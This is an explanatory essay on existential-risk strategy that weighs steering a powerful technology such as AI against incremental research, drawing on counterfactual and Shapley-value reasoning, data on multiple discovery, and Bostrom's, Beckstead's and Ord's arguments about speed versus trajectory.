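# Steering a Major Technology or Making Incremental Contributions: A Question in Existential Risk Strategy

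## The choice between steering a technology and adding to progress

When a powerful technology is coming, a person or funder who cares about the long run can try to influence which form it takes, or keep making small additions to human knowledge and capabilities, in that technology or another field. Writers on existential risk (roughly, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects) have argued for putting influence first. Many of them are longtermists, who think the size of the possible future should affect what people do now. Most of the recent discussion concerns advanced AI, but nuclear physics raised the same choice, and synthetic biology and energy still do.

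Suppose a chemist tests drug candidates by hand against a protein that drives some disease and passes the promising ones to colleagues. She expects AI to transform drug discovery well before she retires, which is reasonable, though the timing is uncertain. Cancer Research UK, in *Data science* (2026), said that AI had not yet solved drug discovery but was revolutionising the field. Martin Borch Jensen, who founded the company Gordian Biotechnology, is more guarded. He told the news outlet Transformer, for *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon*, that AI will hit a bottleneck wherever the answer depends on data that researchers cannot produce at scale, such as data from living animals. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect research in general to accelerate hugely, but drug development to speed up less than mathematics.

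If the chemist still expects the transformation after weighing all this, she can carry on screening. She can also join a team that builds the AI, perhaps to clean up training data or improve a model that predicts which molecules bind to which proteins. Or she can work on how people develop and use the AI. With her training, that could mean testing whether a drug-design model will also design poisons, then helping to write the rules on who may use it.

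### Two ways of adding a little

An incremental contribution is a small addition to a body of work that other people are also advancing. The screening and the improvement to the binding model are both incremental contributions, but the argument for steering applies to them differently, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

The screening adds to a field that AI will affect, and the worry is that AI will soon do the same job so much faster that her results matter only in the meantime. Her work on the binding model adds to the approaching technology itself. The worry there is mostly that another engineer would have made the same improvement a few months later, so she has only made it happen sooner. If the technology is dangerous and the world is not ready for it, speeding it up could even do harm.

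The division isn't always clear. In a job on the AI team, the chemist may do incremental work and also have a chance to influence what the model will refuse to do. Some work in other fields also prepares the world for the technology. If she moved to vaccines, for instance, she might help protect people against a pathogen that someone later designs with AI. The argument depends on the effect of the work, whatever the job title.

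### Comparing the options

A commenter on *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that people should ask whether, given their values, they could be doing something with substantially more impact. The commenter considered it the wrong test to ask whether AI makes their present work useless, because people can nearly always find some reason why what they already do remains useful. Four ideas can help the chemist compare her present work with the alternatives.

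An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying most of humanity's potential. Existential catastrophes would include a war that killed everyone, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove. A terrible war followed by a full recovery would not qualify. The philosopher Toby Ord explains that the category gets so much attention because such a catastrophe could happen in our own time, it would rule out any later recovery, and concerted action could prevent it. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, he writes that work on something close at hand can therefore have effects that do not fade.

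The definition of existential catastrophe is still open. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the candidates, and one issue is whether to judge by the final outcome or by humanity's prospects at the time. If a world builds a doomsday weapon and, by luck, never fires it, nothing is lost in the final outcome, even though humanity's prospects got much worse when the weapon was finished.

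Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A project with a 1 in 100 chance of yielding a drug that saves 10,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as a project certain to save 100. The numbers become very large when the outcome is extinction. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a thousand has an expected gain of a thousandth of everything the future would contain if humanity survived.

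Counterfactual value is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. In *Replaceability*, Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2012), imagined a surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from the age of 25 to 70, saving about 4,000 lives. If she retires at 47, the other surgeons work somewhat more, the hospital hires a replacement, and the roughly 2,000 people she would still have operated on survive anyway. Counterfactual value can also be negative. In 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a bystander pushes the paramedics aside and revives a patient but damages the patient's spine, when the paramedics would have revived the patient without the injury.

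People can make a difference even if someone else might have done the work in their place. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, sometimes came close to denying this in its early days, and later called its own presentation misleadingly simple in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015).

Thinking at the margin means asking what one more unit of effort would add, given the effort already made. Medicine as a whole is enormously valuable, but the 1000th doctor achieves less than the 10th, as Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours remarked in a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. The earlier doctors have already taken the cases where a doctor helps most. A claim about the margin can therefore sound much harsher than it is. Even the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made barbed remarks about the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics,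 suggested only that some of the best minds might switch problems, in a footnote that Haggstrom (2014) quotes in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*.

### What a technology's direction is

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) write in *A narrowing of AI research?* that technological change has "a direction as well as a rate". They mean that several designs can usually serve the same purpose. A car, for example, can run on petrol, steam or electricity. Early military demand pushed nuclear reactors towards a light-water design that suited civilian use less well. In AI, researchers wrote logical rules for computers to follow in the 1950s, encoded the knowledge of human experts in the 1980s, and more recently have mostly trained networks to find patterns in large datasets.

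In the argument for steering, a technology's direction includes which versions people build, in what order, who builds them and under what rules. Two worlds with the same drug-design model would differ in direction if anyone could download it in one and only licensed laboratories could use it in the other. Order matters because a tool that detects engineered pathogens is worth more if it comes before the tool that helps design them.

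Speeding up progress is a different aim from steering it. In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares the world to a ship. Rowing means helping the ship reach its current destination faster, by advancing science, technology and growth, while steering means looking ahead and navigating to a better destination. Ord makes the same distinction in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, where he writes of "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". If the chemist's improvement brings the same AI into the same hands six months sooner, her work counts as rowing. In practice speed and direction affect each other, since a rushed laboratory may skip its tests.

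A technology can also be important without being easy to steer. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel changed nearly everything, but it is very hard to say what anyone could have done early on to make a lasting and foreseeable improvement in how they turned out. Ben Garfinkel made this point in a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018). He granted that AI will probably change the world a great deal, but doubted that this was enough reason to work on it. The case for working on it also depends on leverage, meaning how much one extra unit of effort changes the outcome.

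The widest of these notions is humanity's long-term trajectory, which is how the value of humanity's situation unfolds over its whole future. Ord represents it as a curve. Time runs along the horizontal axis and the height of the curve, v(t), is how much value there is at time t. What counts as value depends on one's ethics. For a classical utilitarian it would be all the happiness at that moment minus all the suffering. If humanity lasts until time τ, the value of its whole future is the area under the curve:

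V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ

If we plot humanity's value over time, the total value equals the average height of the curve multiplied by its length. Both could be very large. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion more years. An action that changes the trajectory is worth the area between the old curve and the new one.

A technology's direction is not the only thing that can change this curve; an asteroid could end it. Many changes in direction would also barely affect it. A different reactor design, for example, might have made power cheaper or safer for some decades and then stopped mattering. The argument for steering is about the cases where a technology's direction does affect the curve's shape.

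### The argument in seven premises

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. ARRIVAL: the technology will probably come soon, whatever this person does. If the chemist turns down the job on the AI team, other people still build the AI.
2. DOMINANCE: its effects will outweigh what other work can achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI that can do research would probably pack a century of technological development into less than ten years, and effects on that scale are the kind the premise has in view.
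3. OVERTAKING: incremental work will soon be redundant, because the technology will do the same job much better. This bears mainly on the screening.
4. CONTINGENCY: more than one direction is still open. Nothing in the science or the economics has already settled which version the world will get.
5. PERSISTENCE: the direction taken will last. Later generations will not simply drift back to where they would have been anyway.
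6. FORESIGHT: people can tell which direction is better, and what promotes it. These are separate abilities. Someone might know that a licensed drug-design model is safer than a freely available one and have no idea how to bring licensing about.
7. LEVERAGE: extra effort moves the direction enough to justify the effort.

Therefore a person in a position to influence the technology's direction should put that ahead of incremental contributions.

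Two of the names closely resemble terms in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022). The paper breaks the value of any feature of the world into its significance (its average value per unit of time) and its persistence (how long it lasts). It then considers how far that value depends on a particular agent's choice. CONTINGENCY in the list above is weaker, since it requires only that the direction could still go more than one way. LEVERAGE covers how much a single person can do about it.

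An example with invented numbers shows how the premises work together. Suppose the chemist stays at the bench and finds a drug that helps 1,000 patients a year, which AI would otherwise have found two years later. Her counterfactual contribution is 2,000 patients. If she instead works on a safety rule that would protect ten million people a year for fifty years, and raises its chance of adoption by one in 100,000, she protects 5,000 people in expectation (ten million times fifty, divided by 100,000). She therefore does more good by steering.

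Changing any one of four assumptions alters this comparison, even though AI remains just as important. If AI takes twenty years to find the drug instead of two (a failure of OVERTAKING), the bench work helps 20,000 patients, far more than steering does. If the rule lapses after ten years (a failure of PERSISTENCE), steering is worth only 1,000. If governments would have adopted the rule anyway (a failure of CONTINGENCY), her effort added nothing. If she has misjudged the rule and it does harm (a failure of FORESIGHT), the 5,000 becomes negative.

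People who find the full conclusion too strong may still accept the weaker claim that some of the effort now going into incremental work should shift to steering. This claim is only about the margin, so it doesn't require OVERTAKING. A field with thousands of chemists may lose very little when one of them leaves, even if no machine ever replaces the rest. The claim doesn't require DOMINANCE either, since the technology has to matter a good deal but need not outweigh everything else people could work on.

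ARRIVAL and PERSISTENCE can be looser. A fair chance that the technology arrives may be enough, provided that present effort can still affect it when it does, and a direction that lasts for decades could be worth influencing even if it isn't permanent. CONTINGENCY and FORESIGHT are still necessary, because without CONTINGENCY the shifted effort changes nothing, and without FORESIGHT it is as likely to do harm as good. LEVERAGE is also necessary, as a comparison between the next person's work on the technology's direction and what that person would have added through incremental research.

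## What a contribution is worth if others would have made it later

Comparing steering with incremental research requires an estimate of what the research would have added. Nick Bostrom offered a way to make one in chapter 15 of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI far more capable than humans, in a passage that Haggstrom reprints. Bostrom thinks of a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one. If somebody else would have found the same thing five years later, the discovery is worth whatever the world gains by having it five years sooner, which may be very little even when the result is profound.

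Bostrom opened the chapter with a colleague's joke that the Fields Medal shows two things about its winner: "that he was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't". Bostrom called the remark harsh but thought it hinted at a truth. He complained that a brilliant mathematician can spend a career on a problem whose main attraction is its famous difficulty, when having the answer a few years sooner helps hardly anyone. He said much the same about parts of academic philosophy. He did not deny that prize-winning theorems matter.

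He then went further and suggested that if machines or enhanced humans will soon be far better at mathematics and philosophy than anyone alive, the quickest route to the deepest answers may be to leave those questions alone for a while. In the meantime, people could work on making sure that humanity gets competent successors to take them up. In the comments under his post, Haggstrom doubted that a general push on AI research would be wise. He took Bostrom to be worried that so few AI researchers were working on how to keep such machines from causing a catastrophe.

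Still, the claim is only about the margin, and Bostrom thought it was probably very good that some people follow their curiosity without thinking about usefulness.

### Counting the years gained

Bostrom's idea fits in a short formula:

value of a discovery = b × t + F

Here b is the benefit per year of having the result, t is the number of years by which the discoverer brought it forward, and F is the value of anything else the result makes possible in the meantime. Bostrom argued that if a theorem serves only as a building block for more theory, getting it early is very valuable only when the further theory is both important and urgent.

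Suppose someone proves a theorem with no urgent use ten years before anyone else would have, and 300 specialists each get as much out of knowing it, every year, as they would from one extra day of healthy life. Over the ten years, the specialists gain the equivalent of 300 × 10 = 3,000 days, or about eight years, of healthy life. If the first practical use is sixty years away, F is zero, because by then people would have had the theorem for fifty years anyway.

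Suppose a vaccine would prevent half the deaths in an epidemic that kills 2,000 people a week. A team that delivers it 13 weeks early saves 13,000 lives. If other laboratories use those weeks to adapt the design to a second strain and save another 2,000 people, F is 2,000 and the total is 15,000. Even if a rival team was only one week behind, being first saves 1,000 lives. The vaccine may be a much smaller intellectual achievement than the theorem, and the time gained is far shorter, but b is very large.

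These figures treat b as constant, which it rarely is. A vaccine that arrives after the epidemic has ended does little good, however many months early it is. The formula also ignores the person who would have made the discovery later. *Superintelligence 29*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, points out that this person will now do something else, which someone else might have done, and so on. If the displaced researcher moves to something useful, the discovery was worth more than b × t + F.

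### Two proofs on the same day

Haggstrom liked Bostrom's idea but noticed that it gives an odd answer in a case he knew well. The case involves assigning n people to n jobs, one each, when every pairing of person and job has a random cost. In 1998 the physicist Giorgio Parisi conjectured that, for one standard distribution of costs, the lowest possible total cost averages 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². Haggstrom's friends Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund proved this in 2003. Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced another proof on the same day that Linusson and Wästlund announced theirs.

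For simplicity, Haggstrom assumed that the teams worked independently (almost true, he said), that a second proof adds nothing to the first (plainly false), and that without either team the proof would have taken another ten years (pure speculation). On these assumptions, Linusson and Wästlund's work has no counterfactual value, because the other team's proof would have appeared the same day anyway. The same reasoning gives their rivals' work no counterfactual value either, even though removing both teams would have delayed the proof by ten years.

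Two things are often worth more together than separately. Haggstrom's example is a hot dog and a bun, each of which he might not want alone. The proofs are stranger, because each one already contains everything of value.

One answer is to divide the credit. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a measure from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups share what they produce together. To find someone's Shapley value, we list every order in which the participants could arrive, note how much that person adds on arrival in each order, and take the average. With two teams there are two orders. If Linusson and Wästlund arrive first they add ten years, and if they arrive second they add nothing:

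½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 years

The other team also gets five, so the shares add up to the ten years the two teams produced. Three teams would get three and a third years each. Sempere applies the same reasoning to Newton and Leibniz, who developed calculus independently, and gives each half the credit.

The shares needn't be equal. In one of Sempere's examples, an organisation has one post and three qualified applicants, all otherwise idle. Any of them would produce 100 units of good in the post. No single applicant has any counterfactual value, since another would take the post. The Shapley value gives each applicant 8.33 units and the organisation 75, because no good is produced without it. The Shapley value divides harm in the same way. If ten people each release a copy of a harmful program and the total damage is 10 million units, each has a Shapley value of minus 1 million, although the nine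 others would have released it anyway.

### Whether shared credit should guide choices

This seems a sensible way to share out praise. Sempere thinks people should also use Shapley values to decide what to do. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. If both give to project P, it produces 15 units of good. Each could instead fund a separate project that produces 10. If each expects the other to choose P, each sees a counterfactual gain of 15 from P and only 10 from the alternative. They both choose P and produce 15 units when they could have produced 20. The Shapley value credits each of them with only 7.5 for P, so both would choose the separate projects if they used it. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the measure "indisputably correct" for cases of cooperation.

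The Shapley value causes a problem if Bob has already given his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can then complete P and create 15 units or go elsewhere and create 10. If she still credits herself with only 7.5 for P, she goes elsewhere and the world loses five units. In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit objected to an older rule of this kind, on which people count their share of the total. Defenders of the Shapley value reply that Alice should treat Bob's payment as a fixed fact, which makes her share of P the full 15. That's right, but counterfactual value gives the same answer. A better reply is that large funders deal with each other year after year and adjust to one another, so fewer decisions are fixed than it seems.

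Duplicated research causes a different problem. Suppose proving Parisi's conjecture is worth ten years of progress, and each of the two teams working on it could instead have done something worth four. A team that compares Shapley values will count five years for the conjecture and four for the alternative, so it will stay. If both teams stay, the world gets ten years of progress, when it could have had fourteen if one had left. Sempere gives an informal proof that people who each maximise Shapley value per dollar will maximise total value, but the proof fails here unless the teams talk to each other and plan as a group. A team that uses counterfactual value instead will make the right choice if it knows its rival is about to finish, because it should see that it's adding nothing and leave.

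Much of the puzzle also disappears if we ask what the work was worth when the teams started, since neither knew how the other would fare. If Linusson and Wästlund had put the chance of a rival proof arriving by the same day at 40 per cent, and were confident of their own, the expected value of their work was 0.6 × 10 = 6 years, even though it looks worthless in hindsight. So someone choosing a project can keep using counterfactual value, provided they estimate the probability of a replacement instead of assuming it is certain. The Shapley value is more useful for sharing out credit, or when several people are deciding together.

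### How replaceable researchers are

Past cases of people making the same discovery at once can inform these probabilities, and many are famous. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray. Brian Potter, whose history of such cases appears in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025), concluded that multiple invention was "extremely common". He mentions that the sociologist Robert Merton had counted 261 examples by 1961. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) recounts that Merton came to think discoveries by one person were the exception that needed explaining.

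A list of famous cases can't tell us how common independent discovery is, because nobody lists the discoveries that had only one discoverer. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews the studies that try to measure it. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians and scientists. Of those who replied, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk per project was about 2.5 per cent. The figure for patents was much lower. From 1998 to 2014 the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first and granted roughly 6.3 million applications, a rate of about 0.02 per cent.

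The best data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They upload each finished structure to a shared database, which normally keeps it hidden for two to six months until publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races in which two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before any could see another's. These races involved 5 per cent of the 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. The winner probably made the structure available no more than a few months sooner than the loser would have. The losing paper still collected 44 per cent of the pair's citations.

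Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to lose such a race after submitting a paper but before publishing it. The average guess was 27 per cent, but the true figure was about 3 per cent. Researchers in this field seem to greatly overestimate how replaceable they are, at least near the end of a project. Teams that lost at an earlier stage took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams beaten at the end, and they tended to add more structures and more analysis of what the protein does, so some of the duplicated effort produced something new.

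Clancy used the figures to estimate how long an idea would go unpublished if a researcher dropped it. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent each year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. At a constant 2.5 per cent, the average wait would be forty years, a much larger t than one might expect from Bostrom's argument.

Important ideas tend to be rediscovered sooner, though. In the structural biology data, proteins that more than one team had solved earned 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. The most popular group of proteins drew nearly fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, as Clancy supposes it might, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12 per cent and the average wait is ten years. So a typical paper may bring its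 result forward by decades, but the result is usually minor, while the prominent problems that win prizes tend to have other people close to solving them. This fits Bostrom's complaint about famous problems fairly well. Clancy thinks the exception is an idea whose importance nobody sees until later, since few people are looking for it.

Mathematics may have less redundancy than biology. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation, and results on one side could stay unknown on the other for decades. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems.

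Another way to measure replaceability is to look at what happens when a leading scientist dies. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent academics who died suddenly. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed down, so the colleagues couldn't easily replace what they had lost.

A field as a whole can make up for the loss of a leading scientist. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, between 1975 and 2003, with similar subfields whose stars had lived. After a star's death, collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, but everyone else published 8.6 per cent more, which made up for the whole loss within five years. The newcomers were mostly outsiders who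 drew on different earlier work, and the increase was largest among the most highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still active.

These fields produced as much work without their star scientist, but the work took a different direction. A leading scientist may therefore affect which ideas a field pursues more than how much it produces, and that effect isn't always good. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to fields organised very differently, such as pure mathematics, with its tiny teams, so we can infer little from their evidence about Fields medallists in particular.

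Competition can also lower the value of being first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that the most promising protein structures attracted more rivals, and that teams completed them faster but less well. They estimated the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. If a researcher finishes three months sooner by doing work that someone else must later redo, b × t overstates the benefit to the world.

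### Whether the work matters as well as the answer

The best objection to Bostrom that Haggstrom could find was that the value of mathematics may lie mainly in the process of discovery, and that it may matter that ordinary humans do the work, but this didn't persuade him. He admitted that he enjoys chess games between grandmasters far more than games between stronger computers, and thought people might feel the same about novels or music. But almost nobody except professional mathematicians can enjoy a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so asking taxpayers to fund mathematics on these grounds comes close to asking them to fund mathematicians' enjoyment.

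A commenter disagreed, writing that mathematicians are trying to understand mathematical structures and that the theorems they prove along the way are only a spin-off. The history of Parisi's conjecture supports this. After their first proof, Linusson and Wästlund proved a more general result in *A proof of a conjecture of Buck, Chan and Robbins*. This also gave them a shorter and simpler proof of Parisi's formula, which offered "a far better insight into the problem". The later proof added this insight even though the formula had already been proved.

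Haggstrom accepted the point about understanding, but asked whether it still matters that unenhanced humans do the work if we count understanding and the organisation of knowledge as part of progress. His question is a good one, because understanding can also come sooner or later. If someone finds a better explanation now that would otherwise have been found in ten years, they have brought it forward by ten years, and the formula applies as before. The process objection defeats Bostrom's argument only if human effort has value of its own that nothing later can supply. Some people believe it does, but that is a reason to keep some human mathematicians at work, which Bostrom never opposed.

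A more practical version of the objection is that hard problems train people. A mathematician who has spent years on a useless conjecture may later be unusually good at an urgent problem. That benefit belongs in F. But working on urgent problems also trains people, so the benefit can justify choosing the useless problem only if that problem trains them better.

### Knowing when a result will be needed

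Another commenter on Haggstrom's post, writing in Swedish, raised a different objection to the formula, arguing that results depend on one another in complicated ways and that nobody can say in advance when one will be needed. Google's original search method relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was about a hundred years old. A fifty-year delay in proving the theorem would have made no difference, but a two-hundred-year delay would have. Fermat's little theorem was more than three centuries old before it was used in cryptography.

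The commenter added that the real breakthrough in both cases was asking an interesting new question. To help mathematics, an AI would therefore have to find new questions, not just solve problems people have already stated.

Haggstrom replied that the difficulty is real but that researchers can't avoid it. They already judge what is worth doing, he argued, or they would have no reason to prefer working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to checking whether some arbitrary range of numbers contains an odd or even number of primes. He also read Bostrom as trying to tempt a few mathematicians into a different problem, not as suggesting that anybody should direct them from above.

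The commenter's examples arguably support Bostrom's argument. When a theorem waits centuries for a use, proving it ten years earlier has no practical benefit. Suppose a mathematician thinks a theorem's first use is equally likely to come in any of the next two hundred years. Proving it ten years early helps only if the use would have come up within those ten years, which has a 5 per cent chance, and then it saves five years of waiting on average. Her ten-year head start is therefore worth about three months of earlier use (0.05 × 5 years).

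Getting a result three months sooner could still be worth a lot if it turned out to have a use like modern cryptography, even if no one knows in advance when that use will come. But it's usually better to work on a problem where people are already waiting for the answer. Some of these are easy to recognise, and the commenter agreed that Ebola treatments and new antibiotics were clearly needed.

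## Arriving sooner compared with ending up somewhere better

A vaccine that arrives 13 weeks early saves lives, even if a rival laboratory would have produced it later. Longtermists accept this but still rank changing direction above gaining speed, mainly because of Nick Bostrom's comparison between delaying a good future and losing it.

### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) first estimated what would be lost by delaying the settlement of other star systems, assuming that people will one day settle them and have lives worth living there. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. Delaying settlement by a century would therefore mean roughly that many fewer lives, or more than ten trillion for every second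 of delay. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that increasing the chance of reaching this future matters more than reaching it sooner, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for hurrying. His reason was that humanity could also lose the whole of this future. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by years or decades at most. If the usable future is a billion years long, then one extra percentage point of probability that humanity reaches it is worth 1 per cent of a billion years, as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years.

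Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who count all future lives should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed maxipok, a rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry notes that many writers now use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss if expansion fails, though Bostrom used it in his paper for the loss from delay.

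The argument depends on treating the absence of future people as a loss. Bostrom also considered people who reject this and care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, sudden extinction would be bad because it would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a terrible disaster, but similar in scale to world poverty or disease. If some people alive today might survive long enough to enjoy the distant future, that is a further reason to prevent extinction, but also to hurry, since they could die of old age first. Anyone who holds this view should give speed much more weight than Bostrom did.

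### Beckstead's amendment

The philosopher Nick Beckstead thought that comparing delay with extinction was incomplete, and he distinguished three kinds of benefit. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the proximate benefit is that the child can see. The cure may also speed up development, because the child can grow up to do work that makes the country's economy grow slightly faster. Some actions also produce a trajectory change, a lasting change in how well the future goes beyond reaching the same stages sooner.

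If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later. His invention therefore brought proximate benefits and sped up development, but probably didn't cause a trajectory change. The US Constitution is more likely to have caused one, because a different group of men could easily have written a different document, and the actual one has been hard to alter ever since.

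Preventing extinction would be an extreme trajectory change, but there are many smaller ones. Bostrom argued that the future may be astronomically valuable, that humanity's long-term potential therefore matters most, and that people should choose their actions mainly by their effect on existential risk. Beckstead accepted all but the last step. Extinction is a much bigger problem than a badly written constitution, but extra effort might still achieve more when spent on the constitution. He concluded instead that people should choose their actions mainly by their expected effect on the world's trajectory, which includes the risk of extinction.

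In his reply, Bostrom pointed out that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be true, but that weakening it all the way to "people should do what is best" makes it useless. He added that existential risk already covers many trajectory changes, since it includes getting permanently stuck in a state far worse than humanity could have reached. He conceded that the concept becomes less useful if likely futures range smoothly from bad to good.

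Beckstead still ranks direction above speed, but his version of the argument gives less support for steering one particular technology. He thought small trajectory changes were so hard to predict that broad measures, such as improving education, science or political institutions, might produce more of them than a narrow plan would. A teacher or researcher could therefore accept his argument and keep doing the same work.

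### Ord's arithmetic

Beckstead's categories don't give the size of each benefit. Ord calculates it from the curve of humanity's value over time, v(t). The area under the curve, V, is its average height v̄ multiplied by its duration τ. He considers four simple ways of changing the curve (advancements, speed-ups, gains and enhancements) and compares them with reducing existential risk. Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value a year today, will last a million years, will average 8 units a year over that time, and will produce 10 units a year at the end. Its future is worth 8 million units. The table gives Ord's formulas and the results for these invented numbers. In the formulas, δ is a small amount added, and γ is the factor by which something is multiplied, which is 1.001 in each example.

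| Change | Effect on V | Scales with | Example | Result in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, end date fixed | (v(τ) − v(0)) × δt | height | All progress comes one year earlier | +9 |
| Advancement, end date moves too | −v(0) × δt | neither | The same | −1 |
| Speed-up, end date fixed | (v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | both | Progress is 0.1% faster for ever | about +2,000 |
| Speed-up, end date moves too | −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | both | The same | about −8,000 |
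| Gain | δv × τ | duration | Every year is better by 0.001 units | +1,000 |
| Enhancement | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | both | Every year is better by 0.1% | +8,000 |
| Lower existential risk | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | both | The chance of survival rises from 80% to 80.08% | +8,000 |

An advancement makes every later stage of development arrive earlier by a fixed time. Suppose all progress comes a year sooner, and something beyond human control, such as an asteroid, fixes the end date. Humanity then skips the coming year at today's level and gets one more year at the final level. If a year at today's level is worth 1 and a year at the final level is worth 10, the gain is 9. The length of the future doesn't affect this gain, which would still be 9 if humanity lasted a billion years with the same values at the start and the end.

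Now suppose humanity will destroy itself with a technology it invents at some stage. If every stage comes a year sooner, so does the catastrophe. Humanity still skips a year at today's level, but it no longer gets an extra year at the end, so it loses 1 unit. In this case progress brings good things earlier without adding more of them.

A speed-up is a permanent increase in the pace of progress, so that humanity does in 1,000 years what would have taken it 1,001. The effect grows with time, which is why the numbers are so much larger. But Ord suspects that many apparent speed-ups are advancements, because someone else would have done the same thing later. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only brought it forward. The phonetic alphabet, which appeared only once, may have been a true speed-up.

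The same doubt applies to gains and enhancements. A gain adds a fixed amount of value to every later year, as saving an irreplaceable work of art might. A scientific discovery usually doesn't count, because someone else would have made it eventually. An enhancement makes every later year better by the same proportion. Ord's best candidates involve lock-in, when a state of affairs becomes impossible to change. If humanity's values will one day become fixed, improving them beforehand could make all of the later future better.

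Reducing existential risk has the same formula as an enhancement, since a higher chance of survival multiplies the expected value of everything that follows. Ord leaves the remaining chance of catastrophe out of the other formulas because including it would reduce all their values by the same proportion. The doubt about later inventors doesn't apply to reducing existential risk, since none of them could undo an extinction.

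If the future lasts a million years, advancing all progress by a year is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord guesses that a one-year advancement might take about a year's work by everyone alive. Raising the chance of survival by one in a million seems much easier.

Advancements would be much more valuable if value grew exponentially until the end date. Reaching each stage sooner would then make every later year better by the same proportion, as an enhancement does. Ord doubts that value could keep growing like this for so long, partly because of physical limits.

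Ord's framework also assumes that value adds up over time and that a benefit counts equally whenever it happens. Many economists discount later benefits, which gives everything more than a century away little weight. With a high enough discount rate, arriving sooner could easily matter more than ending up somewhere better. Ord replies that there are strong moral reasons to treat people equally whenever they live. He adds that the usual reasons for discounting money, such as the interest it could earn, don't apply to wellbeing itself.

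### Whether faster growth could make people safer

In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) describes an argument he often encountered among academics, philanthropists and engineers that contributing to progress should be very valuable. They reason that technological, economic and social progress have gone together with large gains in the past, and that this trend should continue.

Christiano objects in *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013) that faster progress gets us to the same destination sooner. The historical record may show that later stages are better than earlier ones, but this doesn't mean that reaching them sooner improves the outcome. In *The value of prosperity* (2013), he considered what would happen if everyone's real income rose by 1 per cent. This increase would mostly speed up the things people pay for, but the same activity also produces some harmful events as by-products.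 If a catastrophe is one of these by-products, faster growth also brings it closer, as in Ord's case of the moving end date.

The best argument for speed is that arriving sooner could also change where humanity ends up. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which each level of technology carries some yearly chance of catastrophe. Suppose the next level carries a 0.2 per cent yearly chance and lasts for a century, and everything after it is safe. Humanity then has about an 82 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it passes through that level in 50 years instead, the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

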